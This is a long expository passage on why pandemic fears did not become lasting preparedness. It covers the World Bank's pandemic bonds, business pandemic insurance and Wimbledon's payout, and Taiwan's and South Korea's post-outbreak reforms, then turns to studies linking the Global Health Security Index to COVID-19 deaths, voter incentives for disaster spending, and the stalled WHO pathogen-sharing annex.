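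Part of the facility was a cash fund, which a steering body could spend at its discretion. The rest was insurance, and Japan and Germany paid the premiums. In June 2017 the Bank sold $320 million of bonds and arranged another $105 million of cover through swaps, contracts in which the other party takes on the same risk without buying a bond.

An investor who put $1 million into the riskier bonds, Class B, earned about $111,000 a year on top of a benchmark interest rate. If no large outbreak occurred by July 2020, the investor got the $1 million back. If one did, the World Bank could give some or all of that money to the affected countries. The World Bank (2017) reported that investors had asked for far more bonds than it had to sell, which let it offer less interest than it had expected.

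| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds | $225 million | $95 million |
| Swaps | $50 million | $55 million |
| Yearly interest above the benchmark | 6.5% | 11.1% |
| Diseases | influenza, coronaviruses | Ebola and related viruses, coronaviruses, Lassa fever, Rift Valley fever, Crimean-Congo fever |
| Most it could pay for a coronavirus | $45.84 million | $150 million |

According to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), donors paid $107.2 million in premiums over the three years. That is about $36 million a year, or 8.4 percent of the cover, and less than a fifth of the $0.2 billion a year that donors were spending on preparedness aid. None of it paid for preparedness, because the facility's rules allowed countries to spend the money only once they had an outbreak.

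### Why Ebola produced no payout

An Ebola outbreak that began in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo in August 2018 killed more than 2,000 people. Class B covered Ebola, but bondholders lost nothing. Artemis, a trade publication on this kind of investment, reported that the terms required a minimum number of deaths, a minimum rate of spread, and transmission across borders. The outbreak killed enough people to meet the first condition, but only a handful of them died outside Congo.

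Insurers call this "basis risk", the chance that a policyholder suffers a disaster that doesn't meet the policy's payout formula. A formula avoids arguments about the size of the loss, and strict conditions make cover cheaper. But the border rule was a poor fit for Ebola, because it allowed a payout only after health workers had failed to contain the outbreak within one country.

The cash fund, which had no such formula, paid $11.4 million for a smaller Congolese outbreak in 2018 and $50 million for the larger one in 2019. So the facility did help, but with money that donors had given it directly and could have given without any bonds.

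### COVID-19 and the trigger

The conditions for a coronavirus payout were easier to meet, but meeting them was slow. They required at least 250 cases, more than a fifth of them confirmed, and included several other tests. Next Finance's *The Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility* gives the higher death threshold for Class A.

| Condition | When COVID-19 met it |
|---|---|
| 250 deaths in countries eligible to borrow from the Bank | about 1 February 2020, in China |
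| More than 2,500 deaths (Class A) | about 24 February |
| At least 20 deaths in each of two countries | end of February, in China and Iran |
| Twelve weeks since the outbreak began | 24 March, counting from 31 December |
| Exponential growth in cases in eligible countries | 31 March |

AIR Worldwide, the modelling firm that checked the conditions, needed two weeks of data to measure growth, so it could not confirm the 31 March result until 16 April. On 27 April the steering body divided $195.84 million among 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each. The total was the maximum for a coronavirus and took all of Class B and a sixth of Class A. The last of the money reached the countries by the end of September.

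The Bank points out that when COVID-19 met the conditions, the poorest countries had reported only 4,653 cases, or 0.62 percent of the world total. But that percentage implies a world total of about 750,000, the count on 31 March. By 24 April, Artemis reported, the poorest countries had 35,195 cases. Their reported cases had multiplied more than sevenfold during the calculation and allocation, although some of the increase must have come from wider testing.

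Without the twelve-week wait and the growth test, the bonds could have paid out at the end of February, when the poorest countries had hardly any reported cases. Those countries might then have used the money to buy tests and protective equipment before the virus arrived. A later G20 playbook on pandemic finance listed complex trigger criteria among the causes of delay in the COVID-19 response.

The deal was still good value for donors, since the poor countries received $1.83 for every dollar of premium. If the pandemic had begun a year later, after the bonds matured, those countries would have received nothing from the insurance. The Bank committed up to $160 billion to fighting COVID-19, more than 800 times the insurance payout.

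Kim had said in 2017 that the facility was a move away from the cycle of panic and neglect. The Bank let the insurance lapse in July 2020, during the pandemic. The Devex opinion article *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back* objected that the crisis called for more financial preparation for the next outbreak. But the Bank had reasonable grounds for dropping this design, and international donors later chose a more flexible one. The Pandemic Fund's *Emergency Financing Procedures* (2025) describe grants meant to pay for an immediate response and help build longer-term capacity.

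### The policy that businesses did not buy

Ordinary business interruption insurance covers income lost after an event such as a fire, but it often excluded disease. The *PathogenRX Fact Sheet*, from the American insurance broker Marsh, notes that outbreaks usually cause no visible physical damage and are hard to model, so companies had few ways to insure against them. Marsh launched PathogenRX, a policy that covered outbreaks, in May 2018. Munich Re, a German company that mainly insures other insurers, underwrote it, and the epidemic-modelling firm Metabiota supplied the analysis. Buyers could tailor the policy by disease, region or time of year, according to Insurance Journal (2018).

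One possible trigger for a payout was Metabiota's Pathogen Sentiment Index, which scored diseases from 0 to 100 by how much they would frighten the public. Its designers drew on Paul Slovic's research on risk perception and reasoned that hotels and airlines would lose customers to fear as well as to illness, so they tried to measure that fear and insure against its effects.

Steve Christenson, of a Marsh subsidiary, said of pandemic insurance in Twin Cities Business' *Is Pandemic Insurance the Answer?*, "The problem is that nobody bought it." Nathan Wolfe, Metabiota's founder, said much the same in 2020. Munich Re's Gunther Kraut knew of one American health care company that had bought some kind of pandemic cover, but the insurer later stopped selling it for lack of interest.

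The policy had been on sale for only about nineteen months when the outbreak began. Large firms plan their insurance budgets a year ahead, and few finance directors want to be the first in their industry to take on a new cost. Some clients told Marsh that they would consider the policy the following year, and a few might well have bought it eventually.

### Wimbledon's policy

The All England Lawn Tennis Club, which runs the Wimbledon championships, had pandemic insurance. Mick Desmond, then its commercial director, said the club bought it because of the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic among British farm animals and the 2003 SARS outbreak (Tennishead's *Pandemic scares helped Wimbledon to balance the books*). The club reportedly paid about £1.5 million a year for 17 years, or £25.5 million in all.

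The All England Lawn Tennis Club (AELTC) cancelled the 2020 Wimbledon tournament on 1 April. Early reports predicted an insurance payout of £114 million, but the club's accounts to July 2020 recorded £174 million of insurance income, with the final claim still to be agreed. TheStadiumBusiness' *Pandemic insurance leads to £40.5m operating profit for AELTC* (2021) reports that turnover fell from £292 million to £3.8 million, while operating profit fell from £50.1 million to £40.5 million.

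The purchase was sensible even without hindsight. If a cancellation would bring in £174 million, a premium of £1.5 million is fair when the yearly chance of one is

1.5 ÷ 174 = 0.9 percent,

or about once in 116 years. At the predicted payout of £114 million, it would be 1.3 percent. Both figures are close to the 0.5 to 1 percent that Fan, Jamison and Summers cited for a pandemic like that of 1918. So the price was about fair on the evidence then available, and a club that earns nearly all its income in one fortnight had good reason to pay slightly over the odds.

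Hotel chains weren't necessarily foolish to go without pandemic insurance, even though Wimbledon's policy paid off. The club added disease to an existing kind of insurance, for a single event on fixed dates. A hotel chain would have been buying an unfamiliar policy for a loss that could last many months. The club was more unusual in renewing its cover for years after the scare had passed, unlike many buyers of earthquake insurance.

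### Why so few firms bought cover

An obvious explanation is that people underweight rare events, as they did in the Haifa experiment. Metabiota estimated that a severe outbreak lasting months could cut one large hospitality company's annual profits by $300 million to $800 million. The company's chief risk officer thought this worth insuring against, but the company declined to buy coverage. Clients often told Metabiota's staff that nothing like it had happened for a hundred years, so why should they worry now? A survey before a 2010 panel at Davos, the World Economic Forum's yearly meeting, found that 60 percent of chief executives believed the threat of a global outbreak was real, but only 20 percent had an emergency plan.

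Most of this testimony comes from people who were trying to sell the policy, and sellers would rather blame a customer's judgement than their own price. Christenson pointed to both when he said that nobody felt "the risk was there and was worthy of the premiums".

The price could have been a good reason to refuse. If the yearly chance of a claim is 2.2 percent, which is equivalent to Sharma and colleagues' 20 percent per decade, a firm with $100 million of cover has an expected payout of $2.2 million a year. The cover would cost about $0.9 million at Wimbledon's rate, and the firm should take it. It would cost $8.4 million at the World Bank's rate, and many well-informed firms would refuse. This comparison is rough because the Bank's cover was for different diseases and much smaller outbreaks. Marsh and Munich Re expected premiums that could run to millions of dollars, but without the price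 and the sum insured in each offer, no one can tell how many clients refused cover that was worth more than its price.

Pandemic cover is expensive partly because everyone claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms for $100 million each, and each firm has a 2 percent chance of a claim in any year, so the insurer pays out $2 billion a year on average. If the claims are independent, like factory fires, about 20 firms will claim in a typical year and very rarely more than 35, so $3.5 billion is enough for almost any year. If the claims all come from pandemics that hit every firm together, the insurer pays nothing in 49 years out of 50 and $100 billion in the remaining year, and it needs access to that $100 billion every year. If investors charge 5 percent a year for putting that money at risk, the insurer must collect $7 billion a year in premiums to cover an average loss of $2 billion.

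Insurers spread policies across countries to limit their losses from hailstorms and earthquakes, but this helps much less when the disaster is global. Investors in the World Bank's bonds took on $320 million of pandemic risk, while *Financing the Pandemic Cycle* (Fan, Kim and colleagues, 2024) puts the economic damage from COVID-19 in the trillions. Still, Munich Re was offering pandemic insurance, PathogenRX, before 2020 and could not find buyers. The difficulty of insuring shared losses can therefore explain weak demand in that period only if it raised the price.

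Firms may also have expected governments to rescue them. If p is the yearly chance of a pandemic, L a firm's loss and g the share of the loss that taxpayers would cover, then insurance against the loss is worth roughly

p × (1 − g) × L

to the firm. A firm that expects the state to cover half its losses will pay only half as much for insurance. Airlines had grounds for such hopes, because Congress had given them money after the attacks of September 2001. By late May 2020 the American government's rescue spending came to about $2 trillion. There is little direct evidence that executives turned down PathogenRX for this reason, though they would hardly have told a broker so.

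Of these explanations, only the underweighting of rare events attributes the neglect to a misjudgment of the risk. A firm that refuses an overpriced policy or correctly predicts a bailout may understand the risk well. A bailout shifts the neglected risk to taxpayers, and nobody has set money aside for it.

Demand for cover after the outbreak helps to distinguish between the explanations. Buyers approached Munich Re in January 2020, while the virus was still mostly confined to China, and the company refused to sell. Those requests are weak evidence of misperception, because the danger had increased. The hundreds of requests for cover against the *next* outbreak, which came a few months later, are better evidence, because the long-run chance of another pandemic had not changed much but executives had just lived through one. They had also learned how long governments would close businesses and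 how rarely their existing policies would pay, so some of the new demand came from better information.

By then insurers had become the obstacle, because they were withdrawing cover. Wimbledon's chief executive, Richard Lewis, said it was "impossible" to get pandemic cover for 2021, according to Insurance Times. Marsh's *Pandemic Risk Protection* (2020) called for a partnership with government, like the one that has supported terrorism insurance since 2002, to limit insurers' losses in the worst cases so that they could offer affordable cover. Marsh stood to earn commission from such a scheme, but the withdrawal of cover supports its view that insurers needed this protection. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that many businesses still had no cover when a Munich Re unit launched a new pandemic consortium at Lloyd's, the London insurance market.

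Misperception therefore probably reduced demand for insurance before 2020, but correcting it would not have created a large market on its own. Going without insurance is also weaker evidence of neglect than letting a mask stockpile run down, because a payout transfers a financial loss from one party to another and doesn't reduce the number of people who fall ill unless it arrives early enough to help contain an outbreak.

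## South Korea, Taiwan and whether preparedness reduced deaths

In some places, fear of disease did lead to lasting preparation. Taiwan strengthened its disease control after SARS in 2003, and South Korea did the same after MERS in 2015. Within weeks of the first reports from Wuhan, both were using what they had built, and both had few deaths in the first year of COVID-19. It is harder to show that preparation was the reason, because researchers who have compared preparedness with deaths across countries disagree about whether preparedness helped at all.

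### Taiwan after SARS

SARS infected about 668 people in Taiwan and killed 181, according to *Learning From Each Other in the Management of Natural Disaster and COVID-19*. (The WHO later discarded about half of those cases, so its totals are lower.)

Part of the Taiwanese system often credited to SARS predates the outbreak. In 1999 Taiwan passed a Communicable Disease Control Act and merged several agencies into the Taiwan CDC. The act divides the country into regions for disease control and provides for a central body to command the agencies involved (Lin, Wu and Wu, 2020, *Reimagining the Administrative State in Times of Global Health Crisis*). In 2004, the year after SARS, the government opened a permanent command centre for health emergencies.

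On 31 December 2019, the day China reported 27 cases of unexplained pneumonia to the WHO, Taiwanese officials began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan. From 5 January they screened recent visitors to the city who had a fever or respiratory symptoms for 26 viruses, including SARS and MERS, according to *Tourism under the Early Phase of COVID-19 in Four APEC Economies*. Two Taiwanese experts travelled to Wuhan early that month to find out more (*Effectiveness of Epidemic Preventive Policies and Hospital Strategies in Combating COVID-19 Outbreak*).

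The Taiwan CDC activated its epidemic command centre on 20 January, a day before it identified the first imported case. *How Taiwan, a non-WHO member, takes actions in response to COVID-19* describes how officials then traced that patient's contacts and monitored people in quarantine electronically. Britain's pandemic readiness board did not fully resume its work until 23 January.

Taiwan also reused methods from 2003, such as infrared temperature checks and quarantine at airports and seaports. *Policy Decisions and Use of Information Technology to Fight Coronavirus Disease, Taiwan* reports that the country increased its stocks of protective equipment. It apparently did so during the emergency, so this is not evidence that Taiwan had kept a large stockpile since 2003. By late March 2020, Taiwan had 267 known cases, 227 of them imported, and two deaths.

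### South Korea after MERS

South Korea had a pandemic plan before MERS, but it didn't work. After SARS, the WHO had urged countries to plan for pandemics, and in 2007 the Korean disease agency set up a division for public health crises. *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* reports that MERS infected 186 people in South Korea in 2015 and killed 38. Of those infected, 44 percent were patients who caught the virus in one of 17 hospitals. The country lost $2.6 billion in tourism revenue.

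The state auditor found that officials started investigating too late and stopped too early, without considering that the virus might spread inside hospitals (*Infectious disease-related laws*). Testing was also slow, and at first only the national disease agency could do it. *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea* reports that 17 local government laboratories joined on 30 May, five commercial ones on 3 June and 40 hospitals on 6 June. Testing kept increasing after cases began to fall, because laboratories had been unable to keep up with demand.

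The reforms that followed targeted these failures. According to *COVID-19 legislative response and challenges in Republic of Korea*, new laws let officials enforce testing, required them to publish patients' movements, set procedures for choosing isolation facilities and gave people in isolation paid leave. The government also created an emergency operations centre that watches for outbreaks around the clock and regularly runs simulations. In an emergency, regulators could approve a new test in one to two weeks instead of several months (*Experiences and Lessons Learned from COVID-19 Pandemic Management in South Korea*).

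South Korea confirmed its first case of COVID-19 on 20 January 2020 and authorised a commercial test on 4 February. It later opened 633 testing sites, including drive-through clinics, and could soon test more than 20,000 people a day, according to *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development*.

British officials had discussed the same outbreak in Exercise Alice but never finished their briefing paper on South Korea's response.

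### Why these reforms lasted

South Korea's reforms were less than five years old when COVID-19 arrived, so they are weak evidence that preparation can last. Taiwan kept its system going for 17 years, which is much stronger evidence.

The kinds of preparation South Korea and Taiwan chose may be part of the explanation. A rule that speeds up the approval of tests costs almost nothing to keep and doesn't expire, whereas France and the United States had to keep buying masks. France's parliament also passed a law creating a stockpile agency, and the stock still ran down, so legislation alone is not enough. The Taiwan CDC and the Korean operations centre also had ordinary outbreaks to watch for every day. Britain's readiness board had only a future pandemic to work on, so officials could suspend it without anyone outside government noticing.

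The two governments had also been embarrassed in a different way from those of France and the United States, where critics had attacked officials for doing too much about influenza. In South Korea, auditors criticised officials for doing too little. An official who wanted to avoid blame would have learned to do less in France or the United States and more in South Korea. This is a guess about motives, based on very few cases.

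Taiwan and South Korea show that a government can build working institutions after a frightening outbreak, but they don't prove that those institutions kept deaths low, because people usually choose these examples knowing that they did well. China and Canada also suffered badly from SARS, and neither contained COVID-19 in its first weeks as Taiwan did.

South Korea and Taiwan had other advantages. Taiwan is an island, and South Korea's only land border is closed. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* found that among 36 islands, those that kept the strictest border controls for longer had lower excess mortality (deaths above the number expected in normal times). Many South Koreans already wore masks against air pollution and seasonal dust. Both countries had also prepared for a coronavirus because one had struck them before, while Britain had prepared for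 influenza.

### The ranking that put the United States first

Comparing many countries avoids the problem of choosing only those that did well, but it requires a measure of preparedness. The best known is the Global Health Security Index, which two American organisations, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, published with the Economist Intelligence Unit in October 2019. It scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 in six categories: prevention, detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and "risk environment", which includes how effective a government is and how far the public trusts it.

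The United States came first, the United Kingdom second and South Korea ninth. Taiwan, which is not a member of the WHO, received no score.

The correlation between countries' preparedness scores and their COVID-19 death rates depended on when the deaths were counted. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, an early study of deaths up to July 2020, found a weak correlation (0.31) contrary to what the ranking implied: countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths per million. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked at Britain and the larger countries of the European Union. The correlation there was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021.

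### What the larger studies found

In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) studied 177 countries up to September 2021. They looked separately at how many people caught the virus and what share of those people died, since a country might do well on one and badly on the other. Taiwan, for example, had few infections but a high death rate among the infected. They adjusted both figures for conditions that governments can't quickly change, such as age, altitude and income, then compared them with the preparedness scores.

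Neither the index nor the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary assessment that the WHO organises, had any meaningful relationship with infections or with the death rate among the infected. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections, though the infected were no less likely to die. The study could not establish that trust was the cause. If it was, raising every country at least to Denmark's level of trust in government would have prevented 13 percent of the world's infections, and doing the same for trust in other people would have prevented 40 percent. About 60 percent of the variation in infections remained unexplained.

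Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, reached a more favourable result by looking at excess deaths in 183 countries during 2020 and 2021. This measure includes people who died of COVID-19 without a diagnosis. They then adjusted for age with a ratio:

ratio = excess deaths ÷ (d₁n₁ + d₂n₂ + d₃n₃ + …)

Here n is the number of people in each age group, and d is the American death rate from COVID-19 in that group. For example, suppose that at American rates an old country would have 100,000 deaths and a young country of the same size would have 20,000. If the old country actually has 80,000 deaths and the young country has 40,000, the old country has twice as many deaths, but its ratio is 0.8 and the young country's is 2.

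Higher scores were correlated with slightly more excess deaths before this adjustment (0.11) and with fewer after it (−0.39). With income held constant, a score five points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. The world average ratio was 1.79.

*The Global Health Security Index*, a later paper by the New Zealand researcher Boyd with Baker and Wilson, separates islands from other countries. It reports that excess deaths averaged 59 per 100,000 on islands and 193 elsewhere. Index scores made no difference on islands, a group that included the United Kingdom. Elsewhere, higher scores predicted fewer deaths even after the researchers controlled for income and corruption. For a country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000, a score ten points higher predicted about 27 fewer.

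| | Countries | Outcome | Link with higher scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bollyky and colleagues | 177 | infections, and death rate among the infected | none |
| Ledesma and colleagues | 183 | excess deaths, adjusted for age | fewer deaths, but only with one of three sets of estimates |
| Boyd and colleagues | 142 non-islands, 47 islands | excess deaths, adjusted for age | fewer deaths, except on islands |

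### Why the studies disagree

The early studies went wrong mainly because they used reported deaths. Countries with good laboratories and death records find more of their COVID-19 deaths. These countries also tend to score well on the index, and they have older populations. *Flawed data, and hasty Covid-19 conclusions got preparedness wrong* (2026) argues that researchers who relied on reported deaths risked measuring the quality of a country's data instead of its performance.

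Excess deaths have problems of their own, because many countries don't record every death and researchers must estimate the rest. Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. When they switched to estimates from the WHO or *The Economist*, the benefit vanished. They note that those two sources depend more on reported COVID-19 deaths, which poorly prepared countries are likely to undercount. That is a reasonable defence. But the institute fills gaps in the records partly by using other facts about each country, which could build a link with preparedness into the figures. (Some of the researchers also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps publish the index.)

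The choice of estimates can't explain the disagreement with Bollyky and colleagues, who used the same institute's figures. The studies measured different outcomes and handled income differently. Bollyky and colleagues adjusted the outcomes for income, then compared them with preparedness scores that had not been adjusted. In a simple case where income accounts for half the variation in the scores, this method finds only half of the true effect. But trust also tends to be higher in rich countries, and the same method still found a link between trust and infections.

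In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) avoided most of the estimation by using only 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Overall, countries with higher index scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. When the researchers analyzed advanced and emerging economies separately, the relationship weakened and was not statistically significant in most years. The index may therefore have predicted deaths largely because it distinguished richer countries from poorer ones. However, each group has too few countries to rule out a moderate benefit.

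It is also unclear how much to adjust for income. Rich countries have advantages unrelated to preparedness, which is a reason to adjust. But money also pays for laboratories and trained staff, and if these save lives, adjusting for income hides some of the benefit of preparing. Boyd and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which Bollyky and others insist that such studies must properly account for income. Boyd's team did adjust for it and still found a benefit from preparedness in non-island countries.

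### Whether neglect cost lives

On balance, the better data suggest that well-prepared countries had somewhat fewer deaths. Taken at face value, Boyd's estimate implies that ten more points would have saved about 18,000 lives in a country of 67 million people with 100 excess deaths per 100,000. But ten points is a big difference, about the gap between the average advanced and emerging economy in the study by Jang and colleagues, and a government could not have gained that much by restocking masks.

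Of the preparedness categories, risk environment had the strongest relationship with excess deaths in all three studies that examined them. It was also the only category that still predicted fewer deaths when Ledesma and colleagues used the other two sets of estimates. They found no clear benefit from holding exercises. This narrows the disagreement between the two sides, because risk environment includes effective government and public confidence, which are much closer to trust than to stockpiles of respirators. The United States had only the 41st-lowest ratio of 57 high-income countries, and it ranked 30th among them for risk environment.

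The index was also poor at detecting the kind of neglect found in Britain and the United States. Its researchers used public information, so they could see that Britain had a pandemic strategy and held exercises, but they could not read the report of Exercise Cygnus, which found the country's plans insufficient, because the government had not published it. Countries that had let their preparations decay could therefore still score well, which would make preparedness look less useful than it was.

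Comparing Britain with South Korea gives a rough idea of how many deaths better preparation might have prevented. Both are rich, and both confirmed their first cases in January 2020. By the end of that year, before vaccines could have made much difference, COVID-19 had killed more than 70,000 people in the United Kingdom and fewer than 1,000 in South Korea, which has about three-quarters as many people. Closed borders, masks and public trust may explain most of that gap. But if better preparation accounted for even a twentieth of it, Britain's lack of a system for mass testing and tracing led to more than 3,000 deaths in the first year.

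## Why fear did not become preparedness

Well-prepared countries probably had somewhat fewer deaths, so governments probably did harm by letting their preparations lapse. The table compares the main cases, including one where a frightening outbreak did lead to lasting preparation.

| Case | Main fear | Warning | What lapsed | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2010–2020 | Bird flu, until the mild pandemic of 2009 | Advice in 2018 to keep a billion masks | About 1.7 billion masks fell to 100 million | Expiry, a new doctrine, doubts about masks, perhaps ridicule |
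| United States, 2003–2020 | Bioterrorism | Reviews after 2009 and 2014, then Crimson Contagion | 85 million respirators, a third of grant money | Tight budgets, reliance on the market |
| United Kingdom, 2011–2020 | Influenza | Exercises Alice and Cygnus | Most of the lessons of Cygnus | A plan for one virus, too few staff, Brexit |
| Large firms, 2018–2020 | Little | Brokers and modellers | Nothing, since few ever bought cover | Price, inexperience, hope of a bailout |
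| Taiwan and South Korea | SARS and MERS | The outbreaks themselves | Little | (Lasted) cheap rules, agencies with daily work |

Someone had warned the decision-makers in every case, so ignorance explains little. Other explanations are that memories fade, that voters reward rescue more than prevention, that each country leaves the cost to others, that governments fear the wrong form of a hazard, and that false alarms make officials timid. Several of these fit the same row of the table, so we can't choose between them using the record before 2020. The years since are a better test, because almost every adult has now lived through a pandemic.

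### Fading memory

The cycle of panic and neglect had repeated several times before COVID-19. Congress created preparedness grants after the anthrax letters, France bought masks during the bird flu scare, and the United States provided more money in response to Ebola. Each effort later shrank. If that happened because memories faded, people who have lived through a disaster should want more prevention than people who haven't, and they should want less of it as time passes.

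There is some evidence that fear fades after a disaster. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) cites two polls from New Orleans, which Hurricane Katrina flooded in 2005. In late 2006, 30 percent of residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent named flood protection as their top concern. The first poll let people choose two priorities, which exaggerates the fall, but probably not by enough to explain most of it.

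The evidence that experience creates the enthusiasm is weaker. Michael Bechtel and a co-author found that Americans in places prone to wildfires or hurricanes were no more willing to pay for preparedness than people with little exposure to disasters. According to Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021), they concluded that opponents of preparedness spending lacked information about its advantages over relief. This makes sense because people who live through a hurricane see relief arrive but can't see the damage a better levee would have prevented.

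A famous disaster can still persuade people who live far from it. Experts called California's Central Valley levees a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, but large-scale work did not start until after Hurricane Katrina. In 2006, 64 percent of California's voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control, including most voters in Los Angeles, where little of the money would go.

### What voters reward

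In their main study, Healy and Malhotra estimated what presidents gain from spending on disasters. They matched federal spending and disaster damage in about 3,100 American counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief meant spending after a disaster, such as payments to farmers for ruined crops. Preparedness meant spending beforehand, on things like flood control and contingency plans for earthquakes. Their basic equation was

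V = county + year + β₁D + β₂R + β₃P + β₄V₋₁

V is the vote share of the president's party, and V₋₁ is its share at the previous election. D, R and P stand for damage, relief and preparedness over the three years before the vote, each measured as the logarithm of one plus the dollars per person. The county term removes lasting differences between places, such as when one coastal county often floods and always votes Republican. The year term removes national swings.

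This equation puts β₂, the effect of relief, at 0.347. A fuller version, which also takes account of earlier preparedness spending, puts it at 0.454, and Healy and Malhotra used that figure to work out what relief buys. If relief in a county rises from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gains

0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2) = 0.77 percentage points.

At this rate, one extra vote costs about $27,000 in relief. The estimated effect of preparedness, β₃, was slightly below zero and not statistically significant. In the fuller version, even the upper end of its 95 percent confidence interval is less than a sixth of the effect of relief, so a shortage of data does not explain the result.

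Healy and Malhotra also estimated that each dollar of preparedness spending prevented $7.37 of damage within a single four-year election cycle, and about $15 over its lifetime. The first figure has a wide 95 percent range, roughly $1.60 to $13. The next dollar would probably prevent less than the average, since governments tend to fund the most urgent projects first. Still, between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, or about $16 to $1. It is hard to believe this was the best division of the money.

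They then tested several possible explanations for the voters' behaviour. Presidents gained no votes even from preparedness projects that began and ended within one term, so the problem was not that successors took the credit. Voters were not especially forgetful either, since spending in the year before the election earned about as many votes as spending over three years. They rewarded relief only when it came as payments to individuals, not when it paid for shared benefits like clearing debris. Mask stockpiles and public laboratories are also shared benefits. Only 0.4 percent of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would have rewarded more such payments.

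The study covers floods, storms and similar disasters in one country, so it applies to pandemics only by analogy. Other researchers doubt that voters care so little about prevention. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 paper by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who concluded that voters value both preparedness and relief, but that legislators typically assume they prefer relief.

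Both findings could be true, because a survey question draws attention to prevention and an election rarely does. Even if voters do want prevention, legislators who underestimate that support will underspend on it.

Voters may also reward preparedness when they can see it. In the late 1990s, FEMA gave grants of $500,000 or $1 million to 57 communities that worked on disaster plans with local businesses. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democratic vote in their counties improved by 1.9 points relative to other counties. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways.

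### Misjudged risks or different values

A common explanation for neglect is that people would demand more protection if they understood the danger. Friedman tested this before COVID-19 in *Priorities for Preventive Action* by surveying 3,000 Americans about 100 risks to life. He showed them two risks at a time and asked questions such as which had killed more Americans the year before, which was more unfair to its victims, and which the federal government had more responsibility to reduce. A risk's score was the share of these comparisons in which respondents chose it.

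People's ranking of risks by deaths correlated with the true figures at 0.82, and they got 72 percent of the comparisons right. But the harm they thought a risk caused did little to predict whether they wanted the government to spend more on it. In a model that included all the main ratings, a risk's spending priority was 4.1 points higher for each ten-point increase in its unfairness rating, 3.4 points higher for government responsibility, and only 1.1 points higher for harm. The pattern was similar among Republicans and Democrats.

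Friedman's data allow a comparison between pandemics and bioterrorism, which took a large share of the American stockpile's budget:

| Rank among 100 risks | Pandemics | Biological terrorism |
|---|---|---|
| Priority for spending | 37th | 14th |
| Harm last year | 88th | 86th |
| Unfairness to victims | 15th | 9th |
| Government responsibility | 19th | 5th |
| Likely to get worse | 37th | 8th |
| Harm in a disastrous year | 22nd | 9th |

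Bioterrorism won 68 percent of its contests for spending, compared with 59 percent for pandemics. Friedman's model attributes nearly 8 points of the difference to unfairness and responsibility, 3 to the belief that bioterrorism was more likely to get worse, and a tenth of a point to harm. Together, these estimates slightly exceed the actual gap of 9 points. People apparently thought that an attack would wrong its victims more than a pandemic would and that stopping one was more clearly the government's job, although they did not think bioterrorism killed more Americans.

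This evidence is limited for rare disasters because the harm question covered the previous year, when no pandemic had struck, so people who ranked pandemics low were right. The question about a disastrous year is more relevant to expected annual loss, and many of them wrongly ranked pandemics below drunk driving, gang violence and prescription drug overdoses. Drunk driving kills about 10,000 Americans a year, and even in a terrible year its toll would be far below the 586,000 deaths projected in Crimson Contagion.

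People misjudged pandemics, but correcting their views might not have changed their spending priorities much. In Friedman's main model, ratings of harm in a disastrous year did not significantly predict those priorities, although they did in a second analysis based on individual answers. The results are correlations, and Friedman accepts that some people may call a risk unfair to justify spending they already want.

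Public opinion also only partly explains budgets. A rank of 37th out of 100 does not show that people wanted preparedness neglected. War ranked 24th, below diabetes and prescription drug overdoses, yet the United States spends enormous sums on defence.

### A benefit that other countries share

Some preparation mainly protects people abroad. If a laboratory in central Africa catches an outbreak early, every country benefits, including those that paid nothing for it. Suppose each dollar spent on such work prevents B dollars of loss worldwide, and a country bears a share s of that loss. The spending pays for itself, from that country's point of view, only if

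s × B > 1

If B is 10, the world gains ten dollars for every dollar spent, but a country with 3 percent of the world economy, roughly Britain's share, gets back only 30 cents. That country does better by letting others pay. The United States, with about a quarter of the world economy, would get back $2.50 for each dollar.

Countries have tried to deal with a similar problem by treaty. WHO member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but only after postponing its most disputed part, an annex on sharing pathogens. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous new pathogens in return for access to the vaccines, tests and drugs that others developed from them.

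KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) explains the deadlock. Richer countries have agreed that 20 percent of the vaccines made in a pandemic emergency should go to the WHO, but they oppose conditions on using the data, which they say would slow research. Poorer countries remember waiting for COVID-19 vaccines while rich ones bought several times what they needed. Some of them want the data kept in a database open only to users who have signed a contract with the WHO.

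James Love, who runs the non-profit Knowledge Ecology International, has proposed leaving the data open and requiring a contract only when a company wants to sell the resulting product. Sangeeta Shashikant of the Third World Network, another non-profit, objects that poorer countries would by then have lost their bargaining power. She says that if the WHO has to seek a contract from a company five years later, "they can just say no".

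Nine rounds of talks had failed to produce an agreement by November 2026, and more were planned for January to March, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*. The countries reaffirmed their aim of finishing by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

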